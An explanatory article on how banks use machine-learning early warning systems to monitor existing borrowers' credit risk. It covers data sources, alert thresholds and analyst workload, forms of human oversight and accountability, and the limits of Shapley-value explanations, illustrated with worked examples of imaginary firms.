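# Human review in AI early warning systems for bank credit risk: who interprets the output and who is accountable

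## What an early warning system is and who works with it

An early warning system is the set of data, models and procedures that a bank uses to spot borrowers whose ability to repay is getting worse, before they default. It covers loans the bank has already made. A warning is a message that a named borrower's ability to repay may be getting worse. In many banks, a statistical model now raises the warnings, and credit staff work out what each one means and what to do about it.

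An imaginary maker of metal parts has 40 employees, a machinery loan and an overdraft limit of €200,000, of which it uses about €90,000 in a normal month. In February its second-largest customer leaves for a cheaper supplier. The bank doesn't know this, but from March it could see less money coming into the account, and by June average overdraft use has reached €120,000. In August the firm goes over its limit for four days around payday. In September its annual accounts arrive, and they look fine because they cover the year to the previous December, before the customer left. By December the overdraft is near its limit all month, and the following February the firm misses a loan instalment. A banker who waited for that missed instalment would have learned of the trouble eleven months after the first signs appeared in the account.

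In *Credit line usage, checking account activity, and default risk of bank borrowers*, Norden and Weber (2010) found that credit line usage, limit breaches and cash inflows become abnormal about 12 months before a default. A credit line, such as an overdraft, lets a borrower draw and repay money as needed, up to a set limit. The study used more than 3 million monthly account observations from 2002 to 2006, according to ERIM, a research institute that hosted a talk on it. The account data helped most with small businesses and individuals.

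A much longer record comes from Spain, where the central bank keeps a register of almost all company lending. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2007), in *Empirical Analysis of Corporate Credit Lines*, followed some 770,000 credit lines between 1984 and 2005. Firms that did not default used a median of about 43% of their lines. Firms that did default used a median of 50% five years before default and 71% in the year of default. Zhao, Dwyer and Zhang, in *Usage and exposures at default of corporate credit lines*, found the same rise among mid-sized American companies.

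Still, a rising overdraft alone is weak evidence that a firm is in trouble. Fewer than 2% of the firms in the Spanish sample defaulted, and a healthy manufacturer would also draw more to buy steel for a large new order. How much a firm draws also depends on what its lender permits. Zhao and colleagues found that firms with a passing grade from their lender drew more of their credit lines than firms with a worse grade, probably because lenders had already restricted the weaker firms.

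### Default, probability of default and the watchlist

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower fails to repay and the bank loses money. Default is the point at which the bank treats the borrower as having failed to repay, and definitions vary. In the Spanish register, a borrower defaults when a payment is more than 90 days overdue or when the bank classes the borrower as doubtful. Some researchers also count a breach of covenant, a promise in the loan contract such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. Under the Spanish rule, the manufacturer that missed an instalment in February defaults in May, or sooner if its bank classes it as doubtful.

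The probability of default is the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a stated period, usually a year. If a bank gives a group of borrowers a probability of 2%, it expects about two in every hundred to default over the next 12 months. A warning often follows a jump in this number, but a single event can also trigger one. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* list 19 indicators for banks in the European Union to consider. They include the loss of a major contract, earnings more than 10% off forecast, concerns in an auditor's report and a payment 30 days late.

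Under the draft, a bank sets a trigger level for each indicator and names who must follow up. Once a borrower crosses the level, the bank checks on it more often and, where necessary, puts it on the watchlist, the formal list of borrowers under closer monitoring. The head of risk management, the heads of the lending functions and the bank's management body receive regular reports on the watchlist. The European Banking Authority announced the final guidelines in May 2020. They keep early warning indicators and watchlists in one section, according to the outline in Open Risk Manual's *EBA Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring*.

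### Watching a loan after the money has gone out

When a firm applies for a loan, the bank has a file of documents, a date by which to answer and no money at stake yet, and it can refuse. The bank has already lent to the manufacturer, so it can only choose how to treat an existing borrower. Information arrives every day and there is no set date for a decision, so someone has to decide when a change is large enough to deserve attention. Waiting also costs money, because firms heading for default keep drawing on their credit lines. At the Spanish medians, a firm with a €200,000 line would owe €100,000 five years before default and €142,000 in the default year.

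The other difference is that the bank's response can change the outcome. Moody's *Credit risk* contrasts a banker who spots stress six months before a covenant breach with one who spots it two weeks before a missed payment. The first can talk to the borrower, renegotiate the covenant, review the collateral or reduce the loan in stages, while the second can do almost nothing. Moody's sells early warning systems, but it is hard to dispute that an earlier warning gives the bank more options.

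There is less evidence on how much early action achieves. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the international body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes a large regional bank that uses machine learning to monitor its small-business loans. In 2022 the bank flagged over 95% of the loans that later went bad, at least three months before the businesses had trouble paying. It offered the at-risk borrowers new repayment schedules or adjusted credit, and over 80% of them avoided default.

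The first figure is recall, the share of deteriorating borrowers that the system flags. It does not measure how many healthy firms the bank also flagged. This undermines the second figure, because a flagged firm that was never in danger also counts as one that avoided default. Without a comparison group of flagged borrowers whom the bank left alone, nobody can tell how many firms avoided default because of the early contact.

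A bank's response to a warning can also harm the borrower. Norden and Weber found that after early signs of trouble in the account, banks charged higher interest margins and were more likely to cut credit limits. For the manufacturer in August, four days over its limit and short of cash for wages, a lower limit might cause the default the bank feared. A mistaken warning can therefore damage a sound firm, which is a large part of why it matters who reads it.

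### The people and the three lines of defence

Suppose the system raises a warning about the manufacturer in June. The relationship manager, who deals with the firm and has probably visited its factory, is most likely to know about the lost customer. Relationship managers usually have business targets as well, and a borrower on the watchlist is a poor prospect for new business. The credit analyst, who often works in a unit separate from sales, assesses the firm's credit risk from its accounts and payment record.

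A separate group of developers built the model and chose its data and method. An independent validator, who took no part in building it, tests whether it performs as the developers claim. If the firm's condition worsens, the bank passes the loan to a workout unit, whose specialists restructure troubled debts or recover what they can. All of them work under a senior risk executive, normally the chief risk officer, who oversees the bank's credit risk and reports on it to the board.

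Banks arrange these jobs in three lines of defence. The first line is the business units that make loans, and they are responsible for the risk they take on. The second line, risk control, sets limits, challenges the business units and watches the whole portfolio. The third line, internal audit, checks the other two and reports to the board. Relationship managers are in the first line, while the chief risk officer and, usually, validators are in the second.

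The consultancy EY, which advises banks on early warning systems, describes them as alerting both first-line lenders and second-line credit functions. Credit analysts sit in the first line at some banks and in the second at others. If a second-line analyst interprets every warning, they are doing daily work that the second line would otherwise check, which leaves internal audit as the only independent reviewer. The Financial Stability Board would similarly have an AI system in use monitored by staff who did not design or develop it.

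### Six forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers several different arrangements, and the Financial Stability Board listed six common ones in its June 2026 consultation. The definitions below follow the Board's, with early warning examples added as illustrations.

| Form | What it means | In an early warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each output before it takes effect | An analyst confirms or rejects every warning before a borrower goes on the watchlist |
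| AI-in-the-loop | AI supports the people doing the monitoring, who stay in control | A second program tracks how many warnings analysts dismiss and notifies the head of credit when the share jumps |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts, and a person steps in periodically or when needed | The system fills the watchlist itself; an analyst examines low-confidence cases and a monthly sample of the rest |
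| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the system has and within what limits | The chief risk officer lets the system schedule reviews but never cut a credit limit |
| Kill switch | People can halt the system or restrict what it does | A faulty data feed produces warnings on hundreds of sound firms, and risk staff return to manual review |
| Contestability | People affected by an output can appeal and obtain redress | The manufacturer challenges a cut in its limit and shows the bank a new contract |

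A bank can combine these. A kill switch and a route of appeal fit alongside any of the other four, although a borrower can appeal only a decision it knows about, and banks usually don't tell borrowers that they are on an internal watchlist. The boundaries between them are also unclear, since the Board's example of AI-in-the-loop is people responding to automated alerts, which describes almost any early warning system.

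The Board suggests having a person approve every output where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. Early warning only partly fits that description. The manufacturer's decline took a year, so an analyst had plenty of time to review it. But the same bank may watch many thousands of firms, and the analyst's hours are limited.

The Board published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that they remain voluntary, with human oversight in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use. The final text is firmer about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask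 a person for approval. This would matter more for an early warning system that could contact borrowers or change limits by itself than for one that only sends messages to analysts, which has much less autonomy.

### Interpreting, deciding and answering

Human review raises three separate questions that are often discussed as one: who interprets a warning, who decides on action, and who is accountable for the result. Interpreting a warning means working out whether it is correct, what caused it, and whether it calls for action. In the manufacturer's case, an analyst calls the relationship manager in June and learns that a customer has left and that the owner is bidding for a replacement contract. The credit committee then decides what to do. It might keep the limit in place and ask for monthly figures, or demand more collateral.

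Under the European Banking Authority's draft, designated staff analyse how serious an event is and propose a response. A decision-making body then chooses the next step and documents it.

Accountability, the duty to answer for an outcome and bear its consequences, may fall on someone who neither interpreted the warning nor decided how to respond. The analyst may read the warning correctly, but the committee keeps the manufacturer's credit limit and the manufacturer fails owing €200,000. Or the relationship manager may dismiss the warning in June as a seasonal dip, leaving the committee nothing to decide. In either case, the chief risk officer may have to explain the loss to the board without having heard of the manufacturer before. The Financial Stability Board holds that institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the active monitoring. A bank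 therefore cannot blame the model, but this principle does not identify which individual is accountable. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a legal summary of the June report, divides accountability roles among business, technology, legal, compliance, risk and audit functions.

Putting a human in the loop gives a person the power to approve, which establishes who decides. But that person may approve without interpreting the system's output, and someone else may be accountable for any loss.

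Banks and their supervisors can draw on two main positions about where human effort should go. One is that a credit analyst should interpret every warning before the bank acts on it, because only someone who can find out about the borrower can tell whether it has lost a customer or won a large new order. The other is that people should oversee the process as a whole by setting its limits, testing its results and stepping into selected cases, because analysts who must read every warning will have too little attention left for the important ones.

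## How data, models and analysts divide the work

By the time a credit analyst opens a warning, software has usually gathered the borrower's data, calculated a score, compared it with a threshold and put the borrower in a queue. People have already chosen the data sources, the outcome the model predicts and the threshold. Those choices largely determine how many warnings reach the analyst and how long the analyst can spend on each one.

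A typical process has nine stages, though banks differ in how many of them they automate.

| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Loads account data, financial statements, credit bureau records and news | Choose the sources and chase missing accounts |
| Matching | Links each record or article to a borrower | Settle doubtful cases, such as two firms with similar names |
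| Scoring | Checks rules and calculates the risk of trouble | Developers choose the model and its target; validators test it |
| Applying a threshold | Raises a warning when a figure or score crosses the set level | Set the level |
| Ranking | Sorts the warnings | Decide what should put a borrower near the top |
| Human review | Displays the evidence and sometimes drafts a summary | The analyst interprets the warning, often with the relationship manager's help |
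| Watchlist decision | Proposes a category and records the outcome | An analyst, manager or committee accepts or changes the proposal |
| Action | Sends standard letters and requests for documents | The relationship manager talks to the firm; the credit committee changes the terms |
| Feedback | Stores reviewers' verdicts and later defaults | Developers correct the model; validators check the results |

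### Collecting data and matching it to the borrower

News articles are harder to link to the right borrower than payments are, because they carry no account number and many firms have similar names. *Using AI to assess credit risk* (ING, 2018) describes an early large-scale attempt to deal with this problem. ING, a Dutch bank, had built an early warning system with Google and the consultancy PwC. The system processed up to 80,000 articles a day alongside live market data and translated reports from local media. ING's analysts had previously done this search by hand.

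The software described in PwC's *Rapid shift to a digital credit risk alert system* filtered articles by checking first whether each was about the borrower or only mentioned it in passing, and then whether it mattered for credit. A report of a road accident that named the make of car probably didn't matter to the carmaker's lender, while a downgrade by a rating agency did. The software then grouped articles about the same event so that an analyst could read about it once.

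ING's analysts set their own warning criteria, such as a fall in the share price beyond a chosen percentage or a mention in connection with fraud. An analyst with too many warnings could tighten the criteria. Two analysts with similar borrowers might therefore get quite different warnings. Analysts could also comment on the results, which helped ING refine the algorithm, but ING left all decisions to its staff.

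The 2018 version would have been little use for the parts manufacturer. It covered only large companies, public authorities and financial institutions, and a firm with 40 employees seldom appears in the news. The team also left out the bank's own account data, which helped them produce a working version in twelve weeks. By 2023 ING was monitoring its wholesale clients with ARIA, a system that used internal, news and market data, according to *Development of Financial Distress Prediction Model for the Watchlist Classification*, a master's thesis written at the bank (Chen, 2023).

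Other systems search far more widely. Deloitte's *Top Three Questions You'll Get Asked* describes a product that draws on nearly 400,000 sources and covers at least 300 kinds of event that could affect a company's ability to repay. The software checks whether a report is true by measuring how many other sources support it. This should catch an invented story on one obscure website, but it will help less when dozens of outlets copy the same mistaken report.

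Some banks have more basic problems with data. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reviewed how 18 banks manage lending to small and medium-sized businesses, using each bank's documents and a half-day workshop with it. *Extinguishing sparks before the fire* (McDonald, Castro Quintas and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these banks could not retrieve relevant information in time. In some places, smaller borrowers had never regularly sent in their accounts. At such a bank, a borrower without a warning may be healthy, or the bank may have no recent data on it.

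### Rules, scores and the choice of target

A rule-based trigger compares one figure with a fixed threshold. A bank might raise a warning when a firm's average overdraft use over a month exceeds 80% of its limit. The analyst can see at once what caused the warning. But the manufacturer, with its €200,000 limit, would not meet this condition until its average use passed €160,000, and in June it had reached only €120,000. Chen found the same weakness in ARIA's triggers, which were all backward-looking and each used a single variable.

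A machine-learning score combines many figures. Developers give a program the records of thousands of past borrowers and their outcomes, and the program finds which combinations of figures tended to come before trouble. The manufacturer's score could rise in June because its incoming payments are down and its overdraft use is up by a third, even if neither change would break a rule by itself.

Banks guard this kind of data closely, so few published tests use real portfolios. *Early Warning System for Non-Performing Clients* (Germain and Vrins, 2025) is one of the largest, with 5.5 million monthly observations from 2018 to 2022 on 182,491 corporate clients, mostly Belgian, of a major European bank. Its model predicted whether a client would fall 90 days behind on a payment within a set period, such as six months. This happened in only 3.27% of the observations.

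The best single model used XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, and reached an AUC of about 86%. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random client heading for default than to a random client who isn't, so guessing would give 50%. A simpler regression model reached 80%. Cutting the inputs from 692 to 50 barely changed the XGBoost result. The smaller set makes it easier to check where a score came from, although 50 inputs are still a lot for one analyst to consider.

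Germain and Vrins also grouped similar clients and fitted a model to each group. This raised the AUC by only 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that refining the same data further will bring small gains. The loss of a customer might fully explain the manufacturer's account data, but the model would have no record of that loss until somebody at the bank asked about it.

Defaults are also hard to predict because they are rare. Van den Berg (2024) struggled to identify the small class of defaulters among personal customers at another Dutch bank, and had to regroup the customers into three classes (*Predicting the Credit Risk Classification of Retail clients at Rabobank*). For portfolios with few past defaults, ING supplements its statistical models with the experience of risk and front-office staff, according to a filing with the US securities regulator. For these portfolios, human judgement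 is part of the score before anyone reviews a warning.

A bank can instead predict which borrowers belong on the watchlist. In *An analytical approach to credit risk assessment using machine learning models*, Machado, Chen and Osterrieder (2025) compared eight kinds of model for this task, from logistic regression to neural networks. They used internal records and external financial data on commercial customers of a large international bank based in the Netherlands. The bank is very probably ING, where Chen had written the thesis on a watchlist trigger under Machado and Osterrieder's supervision. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting Commercial Customers Credit Risk Through Early Warning Signals Data* (2024), lists its measures as the trigger's precision, its sensitivity to changes in client status, and the time lag.

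A random forest, which combines many decision trees, performed best, with high precision and sensitivity. It anticipated 12.7% of moves to a worse client status and, according to the study, helped prevent 67.6% of the cases that would otherwise have cost the bank money. The percentages differ because they count different things, and many clients who move to a worse status presumably never cause a loss. An analyst who relied on this trigger alone would have had no warning of about seven in eight moves to a worse status. Preventing losses also depends on staff acting on the warnings, so it is safer to read the 67.6% as the share of costly cases in which a warning came early enough to be useful.

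Another drawback of using the watchlist as the target is that staff decide who goes on it. A model trained on their past decisions will tend to repeat them, including any habit among relationship managers of keeping valued customers off the list. If the model's output later matches an analyst's judgment, that is therefore little evidence that the judgment is right.

### Language models and agents

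In 2025 and 2026, banks and their suppliers added language models. The Financial Stability Board describes a medium-sized regional bank that uses one to extract data from small firms' financial documents and draft credit proposals. The time to prepare a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. Loan approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, and the tool extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy.

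The bank uses this tool for new loans, but a similar one could write the summary at the top of a warning. An accuracy just above 80% would be a serious problem there. If nearly a fifth of the figures could be wrong, a careful analyst would have to check them against the accounts, which would use up some of the time the summary saved.

*JevRisk* (2026) reduces this risk by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. The code calculates a set of indicators that follow the European Banking Authority's list and records the evidence for each one. For example, a payment five or more days late counts as a warning sign. A language model then judges the overall risk from these results, which include the indicators the code checked for and did not find. The same list would help an analyst. But the credit data came from people applying to the lender Home Credit, so the work is more useful as a design than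 as evidence about firms that already have loans.

Deloitte and First Abu Dhabi Bank have used agents to adapt the format of warnings to each user's needs and job, according to *Predictive power of early warning system powered by 400k data sources* by Soldatkova, Mirza and Hales. A relationship manager might want questions for the next visit, while a credit analyst wants the figures. The two could then discuss the manufacturer after reading different accounts of it, so both should be able to open the same underlying evidence.

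Agents can also propose the rules themselves. One large international bank in the Financial Stability Board's report has an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in a year. A credit department could work in the same way, with staff approving proposed triggers such as a borrower losing a major customer. A single approval would affect thousands of borrowers, and the credit team may have to wait a year to find out whether the rule works, compared with days for a fraud team.

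### How the threshold sets the analyst's workload

Suppose a bank watches 10,000 borrowers, of whom 200 will deteriorate over the next year. Its model gives every borrower a score, and the bank has to choose the score at which it raises a warning. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy borrowers who get a warning anyway. Here are two possible thresholds for the same model:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
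|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Deteriorating borrowers flagged | 160 | 190 |
| Healthy borrowers flagged | 490 | 1,470 |
| Total warnings | 650 | 1,660 |
| Precision | 25% | 11% |
| Review time at 45 minutes each | 488 hours | 1,245 hours |

Precision is low in both cases because healthy borrowers outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1. An extra percentage point of recall finds two more deteriorating borrowers, while an extra percentage point on the false-positive rate adds 98 false warnings. The lower threshold catches 30 more deteriorating borrowers but produces 1,010 more warnings. At 45 minutes a review, that is about 25 hours of work for each additional borrower caught.

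If the bank lowers the threshold without adding staff, its analysts' 488 hours allow less than 18 minutes for each warning. An analyst could look through the manufacturer's account in that time, but might not reach the relationship manager and hear about the lost customer. The analysts could also keep spending 45 minutes on each warning and stop when their hours run out. If they start with the highest scores, the bank gains nothing from the lower threshold, because they will read the same 650 warnings as under the higher one.

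Ranking therefore works as a second threshold whenever analysts do not have time to review every warning. A bank may prefer to rank by expected loss. A 10% chance of losing €200,000 is an expected loss of €20,000, so the manufacturer would rank below a firm with a 2% chance of costing the bank €5 million, which is an expected loss of €100,000. Some of the better banks in the European Central Bank's review also gave higher priority to warnings in sectors with a worsening outlook. Many others had no indicators for specific sectors, even sectors to which they had lent heavily.

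The Financial Stability Board gives no false-positive rate for the regional bank that flagged over 95% of its bad small-business loans. In the example, a model with 95% recall would produce 196 mistaken warnings at a 2% false-positive rate and 2,940 at a 30% rate. At the lower threshold in the table, 89% of the flagged borrowers would have stayed healthy without any help, which alone would produce a success rate like the regional bank's.

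Raising the threshold delays warnings as well as reducing recall. Beltman, Machado and Osterrieder (2025) found in *Predicting retail customers' distress in the finance industry* that higher thresholds gave warnings closer to the date when a customer fell behind. Beltman (2023) had reported the same pattern in *Developing an Early Warning System for Retail Customer Deterioration*, a thesis at ING in which a combined model reached an AUC of 80%. Both works concern personal customers, but a firm that declines slowly would probably show a similar pattern. A low threshold might produce a warning about the manufacturer in June, and a high one only in October.

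Some banks set their thresholds so high that the warnings are hardly early. McDonald and colleagues found banks that waited until a borrower's interest coverage ratio, its earnings divided by its interest costs, fell below one, when the borrower was no longer earning enough to pay its interest. Other banks relied on overdue payments or even insolvency. Analysts at these banks may have had few warnings to read, but they also had little left to interpret.

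Either analysts or senior management may choose the threshold for a warning. At ING in 2018, individual analysts set their own criteria. EY's *The future of early warning systems in banking* describes trigger levels that follow the bank's risk appetite, strategy and policies, which would make them a matter for senior management. Deloitte suggests starting with high recall and reducing it as confidence in the system grows, and lists the number of warnings staff can handle as one factor to consider.

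A bank can also make the choice by accident. Developers often compare models by their F1 score, as Machado and colleagues did. This score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. In the example, it is 0.38 at the higher threshold and 0.20 at the lower one, so a developer who wanted the best F1 score would choose the higher threshold.

A calculation in money may give the opposite answer. If an analyst's hour costs €80, the 1,010 extra reviews cost about €61,000, or roughly €2,000 for each of the 30 extra catches. That is 1% of the manufacturer's credit limit, so early action would be worthwhile if it saved slightly more than that. This assumes that analysts read the last warning as carefully as the first, though they may tire, and that the 980 additional healthy firms are not harmed. A bank could reasonably decide either way, but F1 doesn't include the cost of reviews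 or harm to healthy firms.

Someone with authority over both credit losses and staffing, in most banks the chief risk officer, should make the decision and record it. *Watchlist early warning intelligence*, from the software company Botminds, describes the company's watchlist tool, which stores the name of the analyst who approved each change of status. If the manufacturer defaulted after an 18-minute review, investigators would need to know not only that name but also who set the threshold and how many warnings the analyst had to read that week.

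Even a fixed threshold can produce a different number of warnings as the economy changes. In the last months of 2022, the share of clients heading for default fell in Germain and Vrins' data, but their model's predictions stayed roughly flat. They corrected this by forecasting the overall default rate from interest rates and then adjusting every client's probability with Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (odds of default forecast for this month ÷ odds of default in the training data)

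Suppose the rate in the training data is 3.27%, the forecast rate is 2%, and a client's probability is 20%. The adjustment lowers the client's odds from 0.25 to about 0.15, and so the probability to 13%. With a threshold of 15%, analysts no longer receive a warning about the client, although nothing about the client has changed. The adjustment doesn't change how clients rank within each month, so it affects how many warnings analysts receive more than which ones come first.

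### From review to the next version of the model

A good system leaves the analyst with questions that need human judgment. The software can show which inputs raised the score, and the better banks in the European Central Bank's review also had tools that projected a borrower's cash flow and calculated its risk ratios. This gives the analyst time to find out why the manufacturer's income fell. Banks with weak systems relied on basic templates and left relationship managers to find the risks and decide when to deal with them. McDonald and colleagues argue that automation gives experts more time to talk to borrowers. This holds only if the bank doesn't fill that time with extra warnings to review.

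The same system may also give the relationship manager a reason to sell. Amato (2023), in *Applications of Early Warning Systems for Customer Segmentation*, reports that ING wanted to extend ARIA to find clients who might buy more of its products. This is a sensible use of the data, but the system could then flag growing use of a credit line as both a sales opportunity and a sign of trouble. It would be better for an analyst without sales targets to decide which it is.

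In the process that McDonald and colleagues recommend, somebody decides after the review whether the borrower returns to normal monitoring, goes into one of several watchlist categories or is labelled "unlikely to pay". Some banks link a high-risk rating directly to a watchlist category. This is consistent and quick, but a borrower's status may change before anyone has interpreted the warning.

Banks can also act before anyone interprets a warning. The best banks in the review sent standard warning letters automatically, with wording that depended on the type of warning and the number of days overdue. For a small loan this is probably the only affordable response, and a letter does much less harm than a cut in the credit limit. If the manufacturer receives a letter in August after four days over its limit, the owner may call the bank and explain. A bank that also automated the cut would lose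 that chance to learn about the customer before reducing the limit.

In the last stage, developers use analysts' verdicts and actual defaults to improve the model. An analyst's verdict is available at once, but it is an opinion. If the relationship manager dismisses the June warning as a seasonal dip and developers retrain the model on that verdict, the model may not flag the next firm with the same pattern. Actual defaults are more reliable evidence, but they take longer to appear, and the bank's own response may have changed the outcome.

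McDonald and colleagues want banks to run checks that include measuring the false-positive rate, how far ahead the warnings come, and whether they lead to the intended action. They also recommend studying the borrowers whom staff add to the watchlist by hand. Some of these will be firms that the system missed, and a bank has few other ways to identify them.

Random checks are much less efficient for this purpose. Some banks in the review had experts re-examine 10 to 20% of automatically approved new loans every month, and a bank could do the same with borrowers who received no warning. At the higher threshold in the example, 9,350 borrowers get no warning and 40 of them are deteriorating. A 10% sample would take about 700 hours to review and contain only about four of the 40.

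## The case for having an analyst interpret each warning

The main argument for having a credit analyst interpret each warning is that the bank needs to know what the trouble is before it can respond sensibly, and a score measures only how likely trouble is. Two borrowers can have the same score for reasons that call for opposite responses.

Deloitte, which sells an early warning system called Risk Alert, calls "humans in the loop" the "secret sauce" of a good system because news and market sentiment contain noise as well as useful information. Lu (2026), a chief risk officer, writes in *Why a hybrid approach works best for AI in credit risk modelling* that AI helps models look beyond quarterly reports but that governance limits full automation. Prenio and Yong (2021) add in *Humans keeping AI in check* that a bank or its supervisor can hold a person to account. They work at the Bank for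 International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives their own views.

Many senior bankers, however, expect to rely less on human review. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, Microsoft and SAS, which sells risk software. Of those surveyed, 76% expected AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031, and 63% said they would use a model with little or no transparency if it gave better results than one they could explain.

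### One warning with two explanations

An imaginary wholesaler of garden furniture has an overdraft limit of €300,000. It buys stock over the winter, sells it to garden centres in spring and receives most of its money in May and June. Its average overdraft use rises from 52% in October to 91%, or €273,000, in January, compared with 74% the previous January. The same month, a trade magazine reports that the wholesaler's largest customer, a chain of garden centres, will buy from fewer suppliers. The software treats the article as bad news and raises a warning.

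One explanation is that the wholesaler is building up seasonal stock and has bought more furniture than last year because the chain gave it orders that used to go to competitors. In that case, its overdraft will fall in June. The other explanation is that the wholesaler lost the chain as a customer in November, after committing to buy the stock, and a third of the furniture now has no buyer. Either way, the bank sees large payments to suppliers and little money coming in, which is normal for this business in January.

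If the firm is growing, it may need a temporary limit of €350,000 to pay for its last shipment, and it could lose the chain's order if the bank cuts the limit. If it has lost the chain, the higher limit would put another €50,000 at risk, and the bank would do better to ask for collateral and a plan to sell the stock. The bank could wait until June to see which explanation is right, but by then garden centres will have bought their furniture for the year. An analyst could probably find out in a day by asking to see the chain's orders.

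Deloitte's *Preventing risks or dealing with consequences* makes a similar argument with an invented steelmaker, GlobalTech. A rating agency warns about GlobalTech's cash, its biggest supplier nears bankruptcy, its share price falls and its quarterly report is late. Together these signs are compelling, though none is conclusive alone. Of the responses Deloitte suggests, talking to the company's managers should come first, because their answers would affect whether it made sense to reduce the loan or tighten the covenants.

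In Deloitte's story, however, the relationship manager does nothing because he believes GlobalTech is too big to fail. Software that combined the signals would have done better. The example therefore supports having an independent analyst interpret warnings more than it supports human judgement in general.

The cost of having an analyst interpret each warning looks modest compared with the losses it could prevent. At the higher threshold in the earlier example, a year's reviews would cost about €39,000, so preventing a single loss of €100,000 would cover about two and a half years of reviews.

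### The questions an analyst has to answer

An analyst interprets a warning mostly by answering six questions rather than by instinct. The order matters because the early questions take little effort to answer and can end the review.

| Question | What the analyst checks | In the wholesaler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data right? | Duplicate payments, missing accounts, the recorded limit | If the system had missed a temporary limit of €400,000, real use would be 68% |
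| Is it about this borrower? | Names, registration numbers and links between firms | The article is about the chain and does not name the wholesaler |
| What caused the change? | Payments, orders and what the owner or relationship manager knows | Larger orders or a lost customer |
| Is it temporary? | The same months in earlier years and the date when money is due | Use should fall in June if the orders exist |
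| Does the bank already know? | The credit file, the watchlist and recent changes to the loan | The relationship manager may have agreed to the larger purchase in autumn |
| What response would help? | The borrower's plans and the bank's options | A temporary increase, or collateral and a plan to sell the stock |

Software can help with all six questions, and is already good at some of them. It can quickly compare this January with the last five, or search the credit file for a note about the purchase. The third question is the hardest to automate, and the answers to the fourth and sixth largely depend on the answer to the third.

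A headline can suggest trouble when the article reports no risk to the company. In *Modeling and Detecting Company Risks from News*, Pei, Vadlamannati and colleagues (2025) selected Bloomberg News articles with a word such as "layoff" or "shrink" in the headline, and asked three people with experience in finance to label the risks to each company. The labelers found no risks in about 28% of the articles. If a system raised a warning on such words alone, more than a quarter of its warnings would be false, even with articles from a good news service.

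Tone is also an unreliable guide, because Pei and colleagues found risks in positive and neutral articles too. One headline reported that shares in the carmaker NIO had soared, then mentioned lingering concerns about its cash. Their best model did fairly well on supply chains and company finances but poorly on competition and on markets and consumers, which is probably where losing a customer would be classified. The models they tested are now old, and current ones would probably do much better. But even a perfect reader could not learn from the magazine article whether the chain had dropped this wholesaler, because the article did not mention it.

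### Explaining a score with Shapley values

An analyst starts with more than a bare number. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a method that gives each input an importance value for a single prediction. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a gain among players who produced it together. In credit, the inputs are the players and the gain is the rise in predicted risk:

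φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

φ(i) is the number of points the method assigns to signal i, and n is the number of signals. S is a group of the other signals, and v(S) is the risk the model predicts from that group alone. The sum covers every possible group, including the empty one. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orderings of the signals in which exactly the signals in S come before signal i. The second bracket is the change in predicted risk when signal i is added to the group.

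Suppose the wholesaler's default risk is 2% with neither signal, 6% with overdraft use alone, 3% with the bad news alone and 10% with both. With two signals there are only two orders:

| Order | Points from overdraft use | Points from bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft use first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Bad news first | 10 − 3 = 7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The two averages add up to 8 points, the full rise from 2% to 10%. On their own, the signals would add 4 points and 1 point. The other 3 points arise only when both signals are present, and the method splits them equally between the two.

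This is useful to the analyst, who now knows to look at the account before the article. But the figures would be the same whether the wholesaler was building up stock for a large order or had lost the customer it bought the stock for. The attribution divides the prediction among the model's inputs, and those inputs are identical in both cases.

### Why an attribution is not a cause

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how an attribution can mislead someone who reads it as a cause. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test for diabetes. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, and so does a breakfast with 100 units of carbohydrate. Someone who reads the Shapley values as causes would conclude that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, when it actually just accounts for a high reading, so there is less need for diabetes to explain it.

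A credit model could easily produce the same result. Large payments to suppliers would explain the wholesaler's high overdraft use, so the method might give those payments a negative value, as if buying inventory made the firm safer. But if the firm bought the furniture for a customer it has since lost, those purchases are the main part of the problem.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of the method that removes the false association, but it needs a diagram of what causes what. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an algorithm to estimate the diagram from the data. Martin and Haufe argue that observations alone cannot generally reveal causes, so a person would still have to supply some knowledge of the business. A bank could build that knowledge into the model once for all its wholesalers, instead of supplying it in each review. The diagram would still not include the chain's decision about this one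 supplier.

Signals that tend to occur together cause another problem. For example, a firm with high overdraft use is also more likely to exceed its limit. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that SHAP may split the importance between closely related inputs, or give one a positive value and the other a negative one. An analyst might then mistake four days over the limit for a good sign.

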